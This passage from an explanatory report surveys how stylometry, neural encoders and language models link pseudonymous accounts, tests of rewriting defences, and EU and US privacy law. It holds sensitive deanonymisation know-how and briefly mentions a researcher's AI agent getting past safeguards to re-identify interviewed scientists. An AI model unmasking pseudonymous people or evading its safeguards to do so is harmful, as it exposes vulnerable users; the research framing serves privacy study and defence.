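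A relative had already named one suspect, so the investigators could compare that person's writing in detail and did not have to search millions of people by style. The warrant allowed them to look for physical proof. A 60% probability would be a poor basis for a conviction, but it was useful for deciding where to look. The case predates neural encoders, so it provides no evidence about their accuracy.

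An encoder could fill the same role by suggesting a suspect, but with much less certainty than a brother's recognition. One reason costco gave for not publishing the code was the worry that a high similarity score, combined with something like the use of Tor, might be enough to justify a warrant.

When a case ends in an arrest, the public record may not show whether writing style helped identify the suspect. If a stylistic match leads investigators to a person and they then find an incriminating email address, the address will be the stronger evidence in court, and the match may never be mentioned. Observers can also credit stylometry with a discovery that came from an ordinary mistake. One commenter noted that the founder of Silk Road had bookmarked a page about stylometry, and another replied that the founder had used a forum account whose email address contained his name.

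### Commercial and journalistic use

A member of the 2022 discussion said they had built a linking system in 2018 and used the idea in two commercial products. The system was meant to identify a company's users, then monitor their skills, morale and schedules. The member said the linking method needed no machine learning. This is the developer's own account and gives no figures for accuracy or customers, so it is evidence that someone tried to sell such a service, but not that the service worked. costco also mentioned companies whose linguists testify in court about who wrote an email, a service that relies on expert analysis of particular texts.

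Unmasking by the press can be equally hard to interpret. In the comments on Ladsgroup's essay, a Wikipedia editor recalled that a partisan news site had exposed and harassed another editor over their edits to a contentious article. The commenter did not say how the site had identified the editor. It could have used writing style, a personal detail, a leak or an old username, so it is unclear whether stylometry was involved.

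An employer may be in a better position than a journalist to use such a method. Wyss and Overdorf give the example of managers who want to know which employee wrote an anonymous Reddit comment about bad experiences at their company. The managers may have only a few dozen plausible authors and years of emails by each. With so few candidates, even a weak method can narrow the list.

Such a search would probably not become public. The researchers who re-identified interviewed scientists published their methods and results, but a company has no similar incentive. It could dismiss the suspected author and give another reason, and the employee might never learn that anyone had compared the texts.

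## Tests of defences

If Ines learned about these methods, she could change how she writes on the health forum, or change what she posts and from which accounts. Researchers have tested the first kind of defence far more than the second.

### Writing in a different style

Adversarial stylometry means deliberately trying to defeat authorship analysis. In the best-known experiment, from 2012, Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt collected at least 6,500 words of existing formal writing from each of 45 people, then asked each person for two new essays of about 500 words. In one, participants described their neighbourhood while trying to hide their usual style, with no advice on how to do it. In the other, they described a day in their life in the style of the novelist Cormac McCarthy. A classifier trained on their earlier writing did little better than guessing who wrote the new essays, and sometimes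 worse.

The experiment had no control group. It compared the disguised essays with the participants' older writing, in which one person's texts often shared a subject, so some of the drop in accuracy may have come from the new assignment rather than the disguise. Wang, Juola and Riddell (2026), in *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment*, reanalysed the original data and found a similar drop. They then repeated the experiment with 65 new people, randomly assigned to write normally, write differently or imitate McCarthy. This time everyone described their neighbourhood. The researchers also used Google Translate to translate the normal essays into another language and back. The table shows how often the classifier identified the right author.

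| Defence | 5 candidates | 10 candidates | 20 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 37% | 30% |
| Translation to German and back | 39% | 27% | 23% |
| Translation to Japanese and back | 35% | 24% | 20% |
| Imitating McCarthy | 35% | 22% | too few writers |
| Writing differently | 29% | 14% | 4% |
| (Random guess) | 20% | 10% | 5% |

Disguise works, and people told only to write differently did best. But even without a defence, the classifier was right only 30% of the time with 20 candidates, compared with 82% with 40 candidates on the writing from 2012. Much of the original drop therefore probably came from the change of assignment.

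The participants had to keep up their disguise for only 500 words, whereas Ines would have to do so for years. The main classifier counted hand-chosen features. A small extra test with a neural network gave broadly the same result, but the experiment did not test the disguises against an encoder trained on a million accounts.

Translating text into another language and back takes less effort but can damage the text. One participant's "footbal" came back as "foot bales". Another's "optomistic" was unchanged, which would help identify someone who always misspells the word. Using an online translator also gives a company a copy of the text, which Wang and colleagues consider an unacceptable risk for a whistleblower. They know of no actively maintained tool for disguising style that a non-technical person could use instead.

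### Rewriting by a language model

A language model can change far more of a text than a translator does, and researchers can train it against the encoder it is supposed to defeat. Bao and Carpuat (2024), in *Keep It Private*, did this with LUAR. Their model produces several rewrites of each post and learns from a reward that is, in simplified form:

reward = 3 log(style distance) + 2 log(meaning kept) + log(fluency) + log(grammar)

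Style distance is one minus the similarity of the LUAR embeddings of the original and the rewrite. The logarithms heavily penalise a rewrite that scores very low on any one measure. For example, a rewrite with a style distance of 0.8 that keeps little of the meaning (0.1) gets −5.3 from the first two terms. One with a style distance of 0.5 that keeps most of the meaning (0.8) gets −2.5, so training favours it.

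The two researchers tested the rewrites in a pool of 68,000 Reddit accounts. With 16 unmodified comments per query, LUAR ranked the right account in its top eight 93% of the time. The researchers report that the rewrites evaded several automated attacks and that human judges found the text quality high. *JAMDEC*, by Fisher, Lu and colleagues (2024), used small language models for the same purpose, partly so that people don't have to send private text to an AI company.

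In *I Am No One*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe a person's sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation from five samples, then rewrite the person's texts to suppress those habits. They did not train against any particular attacker. A classifier's F1 score for identifying the author fell from 77 to 21 on reviews by nine people, and from 66 to 26 on blog posts by ten people. Guessing among so few authors would score around 10.

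Rewriting of any kind gave most of this protection. When the researchers asked for a paraphrase and did not mention style, the scores were 29 for the reviews and 37 for the blogs.

The rewrites also lost some meaning. For example, one blogger's "article on human stupidity" became a "piece about human behavior patterns". A second language model stayed closer to the originals, but the classifier then scored 48 on the reviews instead of 21. The same problem was more severe with methods that add random noise to give a mathematical privacy guarantee. Their strictest setting cut the classifier's score on the blogs to 7 but made the text almost unreadable.

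### Attackers who know about the defence

These tests used a classifier trained only on original texts. An attacker who suspects rewriting can do better by running texts by known authors through a similar tool and training the classifier on the results, so that it learns which clues survive rewriting.

Khan, He and colleagues tested this on the reviews. The classifier scored 77 on the original text. On the defended text, it scored 21 without retraining and 35 with it. The defence still more than halved the score after retraining, but anyone who uses a publicly available tool should expect the higher figure of 35.

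Defences did worse in an earlier test. *A Girl Has A Name, And It's... Adversarial Authorship Attribution for Deobfuscation* (2022) describes a classifier built for disguised documents, whose accuracy came within 5% of what it would have been without the disguise. The disguising tools in that test predate rewriting by today's large language models, which may explain part of the difference. But the newer result covers only nine authors, so it is weak evidence that the problem has been solved.

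### Rewriting a whole account

Most rewriting tools treat each post separately, while an encoder such as LUAR pools many posts. Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification*, tested how well rewriting protects accounts against such pooling. They took two sets of posts from each of 250 Reddit accounts, rewrote both sets and used LUAR to match them. With 16 posts per set, the mean reciprocal rank was 0.93 for Bao and Carpuat's method and 0.55 for JAMDEC, compared with about 0.02 for a random ranking.

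The result for Bao and Carpuat's method is surprising because they had trained it against LUAR. The result probably arose because they compared rewritten posts with original ones. Their reward encourages moving each post away from its original, but it doesn't prevent all of one person's posts from moving in the same direction. Two sets of that person's rewritten posts would then still resemble each other.

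Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer's own method generates several versions of each post and chooses among them with the whole account in view. It gives each version a score, where lower is better:

score = α × (similarity to the account's other set) − (1 − α) × (similarity to the nearest other accounts)

The weight α sets the balance between the two aims. The method reduced the mean reciprocal rank to 0.40, a clear improvement but still far from anonymity. This test may overstate the method's effectiveness, because the method uses a LUAR-based encoder to choose the versions. However, it also did best against an independent attack based on counts of short sequences.

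Ines's main account is already public in her own words, so she could rewrite only the posts on her other account. The test closest to her situation used 500 journalists. The researchers rewrote either the journalists' tweets or their articles, and an encoder compared the rewritten texts with unmodified texts of the other kind. The encoder ranked the right journalist in its top eight for 5–8% of queries with the new rewriting method and 7–15% with the two older methods. Guessing would give 1.6%.

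The second half of the score makes an account resemble other people's accounts. Ma and colleagues warn that this may increase the chance of someone else being mistaken for the author. In Ines's case, that person could be another member of the health forum.

### Facts, interests and posting hours

A good rewrite keeps a post's meaning, which is often what identifies the author. Ma and colleagues inspected their rewritten posts and found that the central events were still there, including the name of a disease and a concern about mental health. They count this as a success because the text remained useful. A rewritten post by Ines would still say that she teaches, has bipolar disorder and sleeps badly in exam season.

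The method from Lermen and colleagues summarises the personal details in each account before comparing accounts, so rewording posts should make little difference. Language models can also remove or blur these details. Lermen and colleagues consider this a more targeted defence, but warn that revealing traces remain. Removing details also limits what people can discuss more than changing their style does. Ines joined the forum to talk about her illness, which she can still do without her favourite punctuation, but not if she has to hide the illness.

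Rewriting Ines's posts does not change when she posts them, and posting hours also help an encoder match accounts. She could delay her posts at random, but then she could not take part in a live conversation.

In their single-text study, Desai and colleagues tested how well models could still identify authors after a change of style. They asked Gemini 4 Argon to make each author's style less recognisable while preserving the content, then asked Claude Opus 5.5 and Argon to name the authors without a list of candidates.

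| Kind of text | Model naming the author | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private peer reviews by six researchers | Both | about 41% | about 15% |
| Public peer reviews | Both | 21–24% | about 15% |
| Reddit comments | Opus 5.5 | 17% | 10% |
| Reddit comments | Argon | 10% | 7% |
| Short stories | Argon | 19% | 16% |
| Research papers | Opus 5.5 | 35% | 31% |

Rewriting helped least with research papers and stories. For papers, another of the study's tests suggests that the topic itself can identify an author, and paraphrasing doesn't hide the topic. When given only the title and abstract of each of 34 recent papers and asked which researchers work on that problem, Opus 5.5 named one of the paper's authors 53% of the time.

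Rewriting protected well-known writers the least. Opus 5.5 identified who wrote 32 of 34 stories by writers it rated as very familiar, and it still identified 27 or 28 after rewriting. The test did not include Claude Fable 5.2, which was better than either model tested at identifying who wrote unmodified texts.

Leaving out one revealing detail may sometimes hide an author better than changing the style of the whole text. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 80% of public peer reviews that cited the reviewer's own work, compared with 17% of those that did not. Reviewers who cite themselves may also be better known, which could explain part of the gap.

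### If everyone used a language model

Someone who rewrites their posts with a language model might blend in if many others use the same model, but may stand out if few do. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, found signs that language models make people's writing more alike. They had three models polish 1,000 Reddit posts and 1,000 research abstracts written before ChatGPT existed. Rewriting reduced the variance in writing complexity by 21–50% across models and kinds of text, while mostly keeping the meaning. They also found that this variance had fallen in Reddit stories, local news and research abstracts since ChatGPT's release in 2022.

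The study did not test whether individuals are becoming harder to tell apart. Variance is an average of squared differences, so a 50% fall in variance reduces the typical spread by only 29%. Complexity is also one trait, while an encoder combines hundreds.

Matching depends on how much people differ from one another compared with how much each person varies from post to post. Suppose Ines averages 20 words per sentence and a stranger averages 24, and each varies by about 4 words between posts. If a model halves all these differences, the averages will be 2 words apart and each person will vary by about 2 words, so the two will be just as easy to tell apart as before.

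The researchers tested whether classifiers could still infer traits such as gender, age group and personality from lightly polished text. The average F1 score fell by about six percentage points but stayed above chance. For gender, it fell from 0.69 to 0.62, where guessing would give 0.50. Light polishing therefore leaves some signals of these traits in the text, and probably some signals of identity too.

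Text that a model writes from scratch seems to hide its user better. *PersonalBench* (2026) had a model write in the style of 50 bloggers and measured the similarity of the results with LUAR. The imitations were less similar to their targets (0.50) than two unrelated bloggers were to each other (0.63). However, an imitation was closer to its target than to another blogger 63% of the time, so a faint trace of the target's style remained.

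Desai and colleagues found something similar in public peer reviews. Models identified the reviewer only 1–4% of the time when a detector had labelled the review as AI-written, while Opus 5.5 identified the reviewer for 28% of the other reviews. People who have AI write their reviews may differ from those who don't, but the gap is large. To use this defence, Ines would have to let an AI describe her illness to people who came to the forum to hear from one another.

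The blogger jefftk proposes that everyone who writes anonymously ask a model to rephrase their text in the style of the journalist Kelsey Piper. Piper could then plausibly deny having written any of it. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) suggests that a verification program would not mistake these imitations for Piper's own writing. The imitations might still serve their purpose, which is to hide the real author.

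An institution can also rewrite everyone's text at once before publishing it. *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for student forum posts. The system produces five versions of each post, each guided by examples from a different group of students with a similar style, and keeps the version closest to the average. The rewritten posts were harder to attribute than the originals, including for a model built to recognise authors. The system doesn't remove names or other personal details, so the institution has to do that separately.

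### Separate accounts and fewer posts

Ines already discusses different subjects on each account, which is one of the most common behavioural defences. This helps against methods that compare interests, since Lermen and colleagues could rarely match film fans whose two accounts had only one film in common. But mentioning cycling on only one site protects her little if she mentions her job, her city and her age on both. She also keeps the same habits of wording when she changes subject.

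Posting less is effective against encoders because they need several posts to link accounts. Ma and colleagues, citing Bao and Carpuat's Reddit test, report that the right account ranked in the top eight for 2% of queries with one comment and 93% of queries with 16.

These figures also support using short-lived accounts. If Ines spread 16 comments over 16 accounts, each would have a 2% chance of placing her main account in the top eight. If those chances are independent, the chance of this happening at least once is 28%, compared with 93% for a single account with all 16 comments. A correct link would also expose only one comment instead of all 16.

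The calculation assumes that nobody can connect the short-lived accounts to one another. If each account mentions a teacher with bipolar disorder, a reader could group them first and then search with all 16 comments. Short-lived accounts also do little to protect prolific writers, whom a model may recognise from a single text. Shorter texts may protect them somewhat. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000, although each group had only about 30 stories.

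The social drawbacks of changing pseudonyms are harder to measure. Members of a support forum remember one another's histories, but someone who arrives under a new name every week has to explain their history again or go without advice that depends on it.

### Deletion and its limits

Deleting a post works against people who look for it later and have no copy. Ines would benefit most from deleting the old concert post. Someone could still connect her two accounts, but would lose the easiest way to find her name from them.

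Deleting a post from a site does not remove it from copies held elsewhere, and such copies often exist. The Hacker News tool from 2025 ran on an archive of comments up to 2023, and Ma and colleagues assembled Reddit posts going back to 2011. Ma and colleagues promise to honour reasonable removal requests, but a writer would have to know that the collection existed and repeat the request to everyone else with a copy.

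Desai and colleagues point out that deleting a post also does not remove what existing language models have learned from it. Deletion can keep the post out of models trained later, if no one has saved it for training. It is therefore most useful soon after posting, when people usually have no reason to worry yet.

### Limits set by platforms and AI companies

Lermen and colleagues suggest that platforms make it harder to collect a candidate pool by limiting how quickly a program can request user data, detecting automated copying and restricting bulk exports. They did not test these measures and say only that the measures may reduce the severity of attacks.

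Access limits help more against broad searches than against targeted ones. If a site let each visitor read 1,000 account histories a day, copying the 89,000 Hacker News accounts from the LinkedIn test would take 89 days, which might deter someone who is merely curious. But a colleague who already suspects one account could read it in an afternoon without nearing the limit. New restrictions also don't affect archives that people have already downloaded.

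AI companies could monitor their services for attempts to unmask people, or train models to refuse. Refusals are currently rare. In the study by Desai and colleagues, even the two Claude models, which refused most often, did so for less than 2% of texts through Anthropic's programming interface. But a company can evidently make the same model refuse much more often. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments when the researchers used the coding tool Claude Code, compared with 14 through the interface.

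Lermen and colleagues doubt that safeguards against re-identification requests would be enough. Their method summarises profiles, computes embeddings and ranks candidates, and each step looks like ordinary work, so a company that blocked such requests would also block many harmless ones. They also note that an earlier researcher's agent got past safeguards when it re-identified interviewed scientists.

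Refusals also apply only to models that a company controls. LUAR and similar encoders are small enough to run on a personal computer, where no provider can see or stop the search.

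## Risks to pseudonymous users and the law that protects them

None of these defences fully hides an account like Ines's, so her privacy also depends on whether anyone looks for her and what the law lets them do. The harm that linking accounts can do depends on what people use pseudonyms for.

### Who posts under a pseudonym, and why

For its report *Anonymity, Privacy, and Security Online* (2013), the Pew Research Center surveyed 792 American internet users. A quarter had posted comments without revealing who they were, and 18% had used a fake name or an untraceable username. More than half had tried to hide from particular people or organisations, but only 5% had tried to hide from the government. Hiding from friends or people from their past was more common. The survey is old, and it may undercount people who post under a username out of habit and don't think of it as hiding.

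For *Why Do People Seek Anonymity on the Internet?* (2013), Kang, Brown and Kiesler interviewed 44 people from America, Asia, Europe and Africa who had sought anonymity online. Their uses for it included looking for support, sharing creative work and discussing politics. About half also described using it for something illegal, malicious or socially disapproved of.

Several studies of Reddit look at throwaway accounts, which people open for one or a few posts. *Mental Health Discourse on reddit* (De Choudhury and De, 2014) found that people using these accounts wrote about mental illness with fewer inhibitions. Andalibi, Haimson and colleagues (2016) found that survivors of sexual abuse who posted from throwaway accounts were more likely to ask for support. *This is a Throwaway Account* (Leavitt, 2015) found that women were much more likely than men to use throwaway accounts.

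Others keep several lasting accounts, as Ines does. In *Too Gay for Facebook* (2018), DeVito, Walker and Birnholtz interviewed LGBTQ+ people who chose what to reveal on each platform based on who could see it. People also commonly use pseudonyms to complain about work. Wyss and Overdorf note that anonymous comments about bad employers are common on Reddit, and that other users often vote them to the top of a discussion.

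These studies explain why people want pseudonyms, but they don't measure how many accounts are used for each purpose. The interviewees were small groups of volunteers, and people with the most to hide are probably the least likely to volunteer.

### Exposure of a name and merging of accounts

People have lost their jobs and their liberty because they were exposed, although in the best-known cases it was not their writing that identified them. In 2021 an American priest resigned from a senior post after a Catholic newsletter traced supposedly anonymous location data from a gay dating app to his phone. In 2022 a US jury convicted a former Twitter employee of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said the employee had looked up contact details behind an account that criticised the Saudi government.

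The harm from exposure is well documented, but harm from exposure by an encoder is still only predicted. The closest cases are the scientists whom researchers re-identified from interview transcripts, and no one has reported harm to those scientists as a result.

Lermen and colleagues expect the threat to grow because searches are getting cheaper. They think that language models mostly use clues a skilled investigator would also notice, but that few pseudonymous users were ever worth an investigator's time. In a comment under *LLM-Assisted Deanonymization* (Schneier, 2026), a blog post about their study, a reader argues that the change mainly affects people who assumed nobody would bother to identify them, since those who were already likely targets had reason to be careful.

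Linking two accounts can harm their owner even if it doesn't reveal the owner's name. If another cycling enthusiast discovered that the forum account was Ines's, everyone who knew her main account could learn about her illness. She would lose control over who knows what about her, and deleting one of the accounts would not undo that.

This harm has also occurred by other means. In *How Facebook Outs Sex Workers* (2017), the news site Gizmodo reported that Facebook recommended some of a sex worker's clients to her as possible friends, even though she had kept her work identity off the site. The recommendations suggested a connection between two groups of people she had kept apart, though Facebook had published no secret. Hacker News members described surprise and unease, rather than lasting damage, after the search tool found their second accounts.

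### False accusation and silence

An encoder can also harm people who have no second account by wrongly matching them to someone else's posts. Such a match could lead to a false accusation like the one that followed the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, when Reddit users compared photographs and wrongly named a missing student as a suspect. Strangers then harassed the student's family. There is no public case of an encoder's match leading to such an accusation, although one could easily have stayed secret.

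A false match is also hard to disprove. If a colleague wrongly claimed that Ines wrote a post, she could point to differences in style, but her best evidence might be her real account, and showing it would reveal her pseudonym.

Fear of exposure can keep people from speaking even when nobody is trying to identify them. In *Privacy, Anonymity, and Perceived Risk in Open Collaboration*, Forte, Andalibi and Greenstadt (2017) interviewed 23 Wikipedia editors and users of the anonymity network Tor. The interviewees feared harassment, violence and losing their jobs, and some had limited what they contributed because of these fears.

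Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects dropped suddenly after the June 2013 revelations about US government surveillance. Penney later surveyed more than 1,200 American adults, and 62% said they would be less likely to write about certain topics online if they knew the government was watching. Neither study measured whether people posted less, because the first tracked reading and the second relied on respondents' predictions of their own behaviour, which are not always accurate.

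The claim that account linking in particular silences people is so far a projection. One reader of Schneier's post reported avoiding certain countries because accounts could be linked, but that is an anecdote. The effect also depends on how well people believe encoders work rather than on how well they do. An exaggerated claim about their accuracy could keep someone like Ines off a support forum even if no search would have found her.

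### The case for linking accounts

Pseudonyms also protect people who harm others. In *The State of Online Harassment* (2021), Pew found that 41% of American adults had been harassed online, and 25% had experienced severe forms such as stalking or physical threats. Banning a harasser does little to protect the victim if the harasser can open a new account the same day and start again.

Coordinated deception gives platforms a second reason to link accounts. Facebook told the US Congress in 2017 that posts by a Russian organisation posing as American activists might have reached 126 million people. A reader who sees the same opinion from 20 accounts cannot tell whether 20 people hold it. Wyss and Overdorf list detecting networks of deceptive accounts and enforcing platform rules among the protective uses of authorship methods.

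Defenders of linking can argue that a moderator needs to know only that two accounts share an owner, not who the owner is. The platform already holds both accounts and can link them privately. Critics reply that outsiders can use the same methods, and that a tool built to find abusers finds their victims equally well. If a woman leaves a violent partner and starts again under a new username, an encoder can link her old and new accounts just as it can link those of a banned user who comes back.

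The evidence that identification improves behaviour is weak. South Korea began requiring users of large websites to verify their identities in 2007, but its Constitutional Court struck the rule down in 2012, partly because it had not meaningfully reduced illegal posts. Rost, Stahel and Frey (2016) found that commenters on a German petition site who gave their names were more aggressive than those who did not. Both results concern abuse in general and provide little evidence about the small group of persistent offenders whose accounts platforms most want to link. No published trial has measured how much harassment linking accounts with an encoder prevents.

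The risk to users depends more on who can link accounts, and for what purpose, than on the method. A platform that compares a new account only with recently banned ones is running a limited search, and it can have a person review any match. A public search tool that compares all accounts with each other mostly exposes people who have broken no rules.

### When a post or an embedding is personal data in the EU

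The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, applies only to personal data, which it defines as information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The first legal question in the EU is therefore whether Ines's posts meet that definition.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, explains both parts of this definition in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for public consultation. Information can relate to someone through its content, purpose or effect. Identifying people means distinguishing them from others in a given context, so that someone could treat them differently. This does not require a name, and the draft's examples include "the one with the northern accent".

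Ines's posts describe her health and her job, so they relate to her. The operator of the health forum probably holds her email address and can identify her. Whether a stranger who has only the posts can identify her depends on what the stranger could do to find her.

The draft does not discuss embeddings of writing, but it describes a closely related case. Several websites turn the settings of each visitor's device into a code and send it to an advertising company, without names or email addresses. The company uses the code to recognise visitors across the sites and choose which adverts to show them. The EDPB considers both the settings and the code to be identifying, even for the company.

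An embedding that someone computes to find Ines's other account summarises how she writes, and it has the same function of picking her out from everyone else. By the draft's reasoning, it is very likely personal data for the person who computes it. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has not ruled on embeddings of writing style.

The draft also gives three tests for data that an organisation wants to treat as anonymous: no record is unique, nobody can link a record to other data about the same person, and nobody can infer anything specific and meaningful about an individual from the data. Data that fails a test may still be anonymous, but it needs further analysis. A collection of posts without usernames would usually fail the second test. The EDPB expects data to pass that test if nothing similar about the person exists elsewhere, but encoders can link accounts because a person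 writes similarly on different sites.

### Means reasonably likely to be used

Almost any text could identify its author in theory, so the GDPR considers only the means of identification that someone is reasonably likely to use. The Court of Justice excludes means where identification would be illegal, impossible, or take disproportionate time, cost and labour, because the risk of identification is then insignificant in practice.

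This limit changes with technology. In tests by Lermen and colleagues, an agent's search for one person cost a few dollars, which is hardly disproportionate. The EDPB expects AI, particularly agents, to reduce the cost of such techniques and the time needed to gather public information from several places. It adds that once-anonymous data becomes personal again if the risk of identification is no longer insignificant.

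Several other points in the draft bear on account linking:

- If data is public, anyone may be able to obtain it by means reasonably likely to be used.
- A ban in a contract is not a legal prohibition, so a website's terms against copying do not make its posts anonymous.
- Organisations should be wary of assuming that nobody has a motive to identify people, since motives are hard to prove and can change.
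- The people who might do so can include partners, friends, colleagues and journalists.

That list includes the colleague who wants to find Ines's secret account. In *Anonymisation After SRB*, the blogger digidata accepts the board's general approach but considers the list too broad, because it encourages organisations to plan for the worst attacker they can imagine. The draft says that not every kind of attacker matters in every case, but gives little help in deciding which do.

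A technique can count as identification even if it identifies only one person in a large dataset and might be wrong, but it must give enough confidence to treat that person differently. In the draft's example, a method that infers salaries does not count if it is right about one employee but nobody can tell which one.

An encoder with a loose threshold resembles this example, since nearly all the accounts it flags belong to strangers. A method that reports few matches, 90% of them correct, is much closer to identification as the draft describes it. The EDPB sets no percentage, so courts and regulators would have to decide where between these two cases the law begins to apply.

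### The ruling in EDPS v SRB

The draft follows a judgment of 4 September 2025, *Case C-413/23 P* of the Court of Justice of the EU (2025), usually called EDPS v SRB. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, had invited former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank to comment on its decisions. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte, which did not have the key. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU institutions, decided that the SRB should have told the commenters about the transfer.

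The case arose under the data protection rules for EU institutions, which define personal data in the same way as the GDPR. Two parts of the ruling affect pseudonymous users: one strengthens their protection and the other weakens it.

The first part favours users. The Court of Justice held that personal opinions express a person's thinking and are therefore necessarily closely linked to that person, according to the Maltese data protection authority, the IDPC. It disagreed with a lower court, which had held that the supervisor needed to examine the content, purpose and effect of the comments before concluding that they related to the people who wrote them. So an opinion that Ines posts on the forum relates to her even if it contains no fact about her life.

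The second part can weaken protection. According to the SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, the Court held that data with the names replaced by codes is not always personal data for everyone. If the codes prevent a recipient from identifying anyone, the data may be anonymous for that recipient. So the same comments can be personal data for the agency but not for the consultants.

But the agency still had to inform people about who would receive their comments. As the legal journal eucrim explains, the Court assessed this duty from the agency's point of view, at the time it collected the data. The Court set aside the lower court's decision and sent the case back.

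In account linking, whether posts count as personal data for a recipient depends largely on whether the recipient can identify their author. Deloitte had coded comments but no key. Someone who holds Ines's forum posts, an encoder and a public archive of the discussion site has something like a key. A company that stored the posts and had no realistic way to identify her could more plausibly argue that they were anonymous in its hands. According to the EDPB, however, the posts become personal data for the company too if it is reasonably likely to pass them on to someone who can identify her.

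### Pseudonyms and pseudonymisation

In the GDPR, "pseudonymisation" means that an organisation processes data so that nobody can attribute it to a particular person without extra information, which the organisation keeps separately and protects. The term does not refer to a user's choice of a username. If a researcher replaced a user's name on the platform with a random code but published the posts word for word, anyone could paste a sentence into a search engine and find the original.

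The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) has been working on guidance about pseudonymisation for years and adopted a first version for consultation on 16 January 2025 (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2025, *The EDPB 01/2025 Guidelines on Pseudonymisation*). Eight months later, the judgment in EDPS v SRB made some of that text uncertain. The board then held an event on the judgment's consequences with 115 participants from industry, charities, universities and public bodies, according to the law firm blog Inside Privacy. The EDPB's report on the event (2026) records the participants' views without committing the board to any of them. The final guidance was still in preparation in February 2026.

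### What the GDPR requires of a searcher

If the posts are personal data, someone who collects and compares them needs a legal basis. Consent is unrealistic, because the searcher would have to find Ines before asking her permission. The usual alternative is a legitimate interest, which the searcher has to weigh against the interests of the people in the data.

A platform looking for banned harassers has a strong case for linking accounts, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. The Act also entitles suspended users to an explanation and to a complaint procedure that is not fully automated, which offers some protection against false matches. An employer trying to find the author of a critical post has a much weaker case.

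The EDPB discusses this balance in its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). The guidelines concern training generative models, so they do not directly cover a search for someone's second account, but the legal test is the same. According to the law firm SKW Schwarz, the EDPB gives weight to the chilling effect of feeling watched and to what people could reasonably expect, including whether a website tried to block automated copying. Ines probably expects other patients to read her posts, but does not expect a program to compare them with everything she has written elsewhere.

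The GDPR prohibits processing data about health, sexual orientation or political opinions unless an exception applies. The Court of Justice has held that this prohibition also covers data from which someone can deduce a person's sexual orientation. One exception covers data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. A searcher might claim that Ines did so by posting on an open forum. She could answer that she disclosed her illness only under a username, and that the searcher's method connected it to a named teacher. The Court interprets the exception narrowly but has not decided a case like hers.

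The GDPR does not cover purely personal or household activities, so it may not apply to a colleague who runs a search out of curiosity and tells nobody. It would apply if the colleague published the result. The police follow a separate EU directive.

The closest precedent for enforcement is the case of Clearview AI, an American company that copied billions of photographs from public websites and turned the faces into vectors so that its clients could search for a person by photograph. The French and Italian regulators each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. All three rejected the view that public photographs are free for any use. Clearview has disputed that European regulators have power over it, which shows how hard it is to enforce the rules against a company without an office in the EU. Enforcing them against someone who runs a small encoder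 at home would be even harder, because no regulator would know about it.

### The proposal to change the definition

The EU definition of personal data may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. It would have added a paragraph to the definition saying that information is not personal data for one organisation merely because another can identify the person. The Commission justified this addition with the ruling in EDPS v SRB.

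The change would have made little difference to anyone who uses an encoder to identify people, since they have the means to do so. It would have mattered more to companies that collect posts in bulk. Such a company could have argued that the people in its archive were not identifiable to it, and that it therefore owed them no notice, access or deletion, even though someone else could still have searched the archive.

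The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor opposed the new definition in a joint opinion. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the Cypriot presidency of the Council, which represents the member states' governments, removed the definition entirely in a draft of 20 February 2026. The digital rights group EDRi welcomed the removal in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

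The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 and announced it in the press release *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the position keeps the current definition and adds an amendment on pseudonymisation. The Brussels Times article *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that new wording would also clarify when a person is identifiable. That clarification could matter as much as the definition, because it may settle how the law treats someone a recipient could identify only with some effort.

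The European Parliament has to agree its own position before negotiations can begin. Its industry and civil liberties committees share responsibility for the file. In its *Ranking* (2026) of members' proposals, the campaign group noyb counted over 1,000 amendments on data protection and online privacy. On 19 November 2026, a year after the proposal, a coalition of civil society groups, consumer associations, trade unions and researchers urged legislators not to weaken people's rights. The French human rights league LDH published the appeal, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026). The existing definition applies until a new law passes.

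### Anonymous speech in the United States

The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech, limits the government's power to make people reveal who they are. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court refused to let Alabama obtain the membership list of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation whose members had lost jobs and received threats when their names became known. In *Talley v. California* (1960), it struck down a Los Angeles rule requiring every handbill to name its author.

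The leading case is *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). Ohio had fined a woman who handed out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. The Court held that an author's decision to remain anonymous is part of the freedom of speech, like the choice of what to include in the text. It accepted that people can abuse anonymity, but held that the state could punish fraud or libel directly instead of banning all unsigned leaflets.

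Online, disputes usually begin when someone sues an unknown user and asks a court to make the platform reveal the user's identity. The Supreme Court has never said what the person suing must show, so lower courts have developed their own tests. The best known comes from *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), in which a New Jersey software company wanted to know who had criticised it on a Yahoo message board. The appeals court set out five steps:

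1. The company must try to notify the user and allow time to respond.
2. It must quote the exact statements that it considers unlawful.
3. It must state a valid legal claim.
4. It must produce evidence for every element of that claim.
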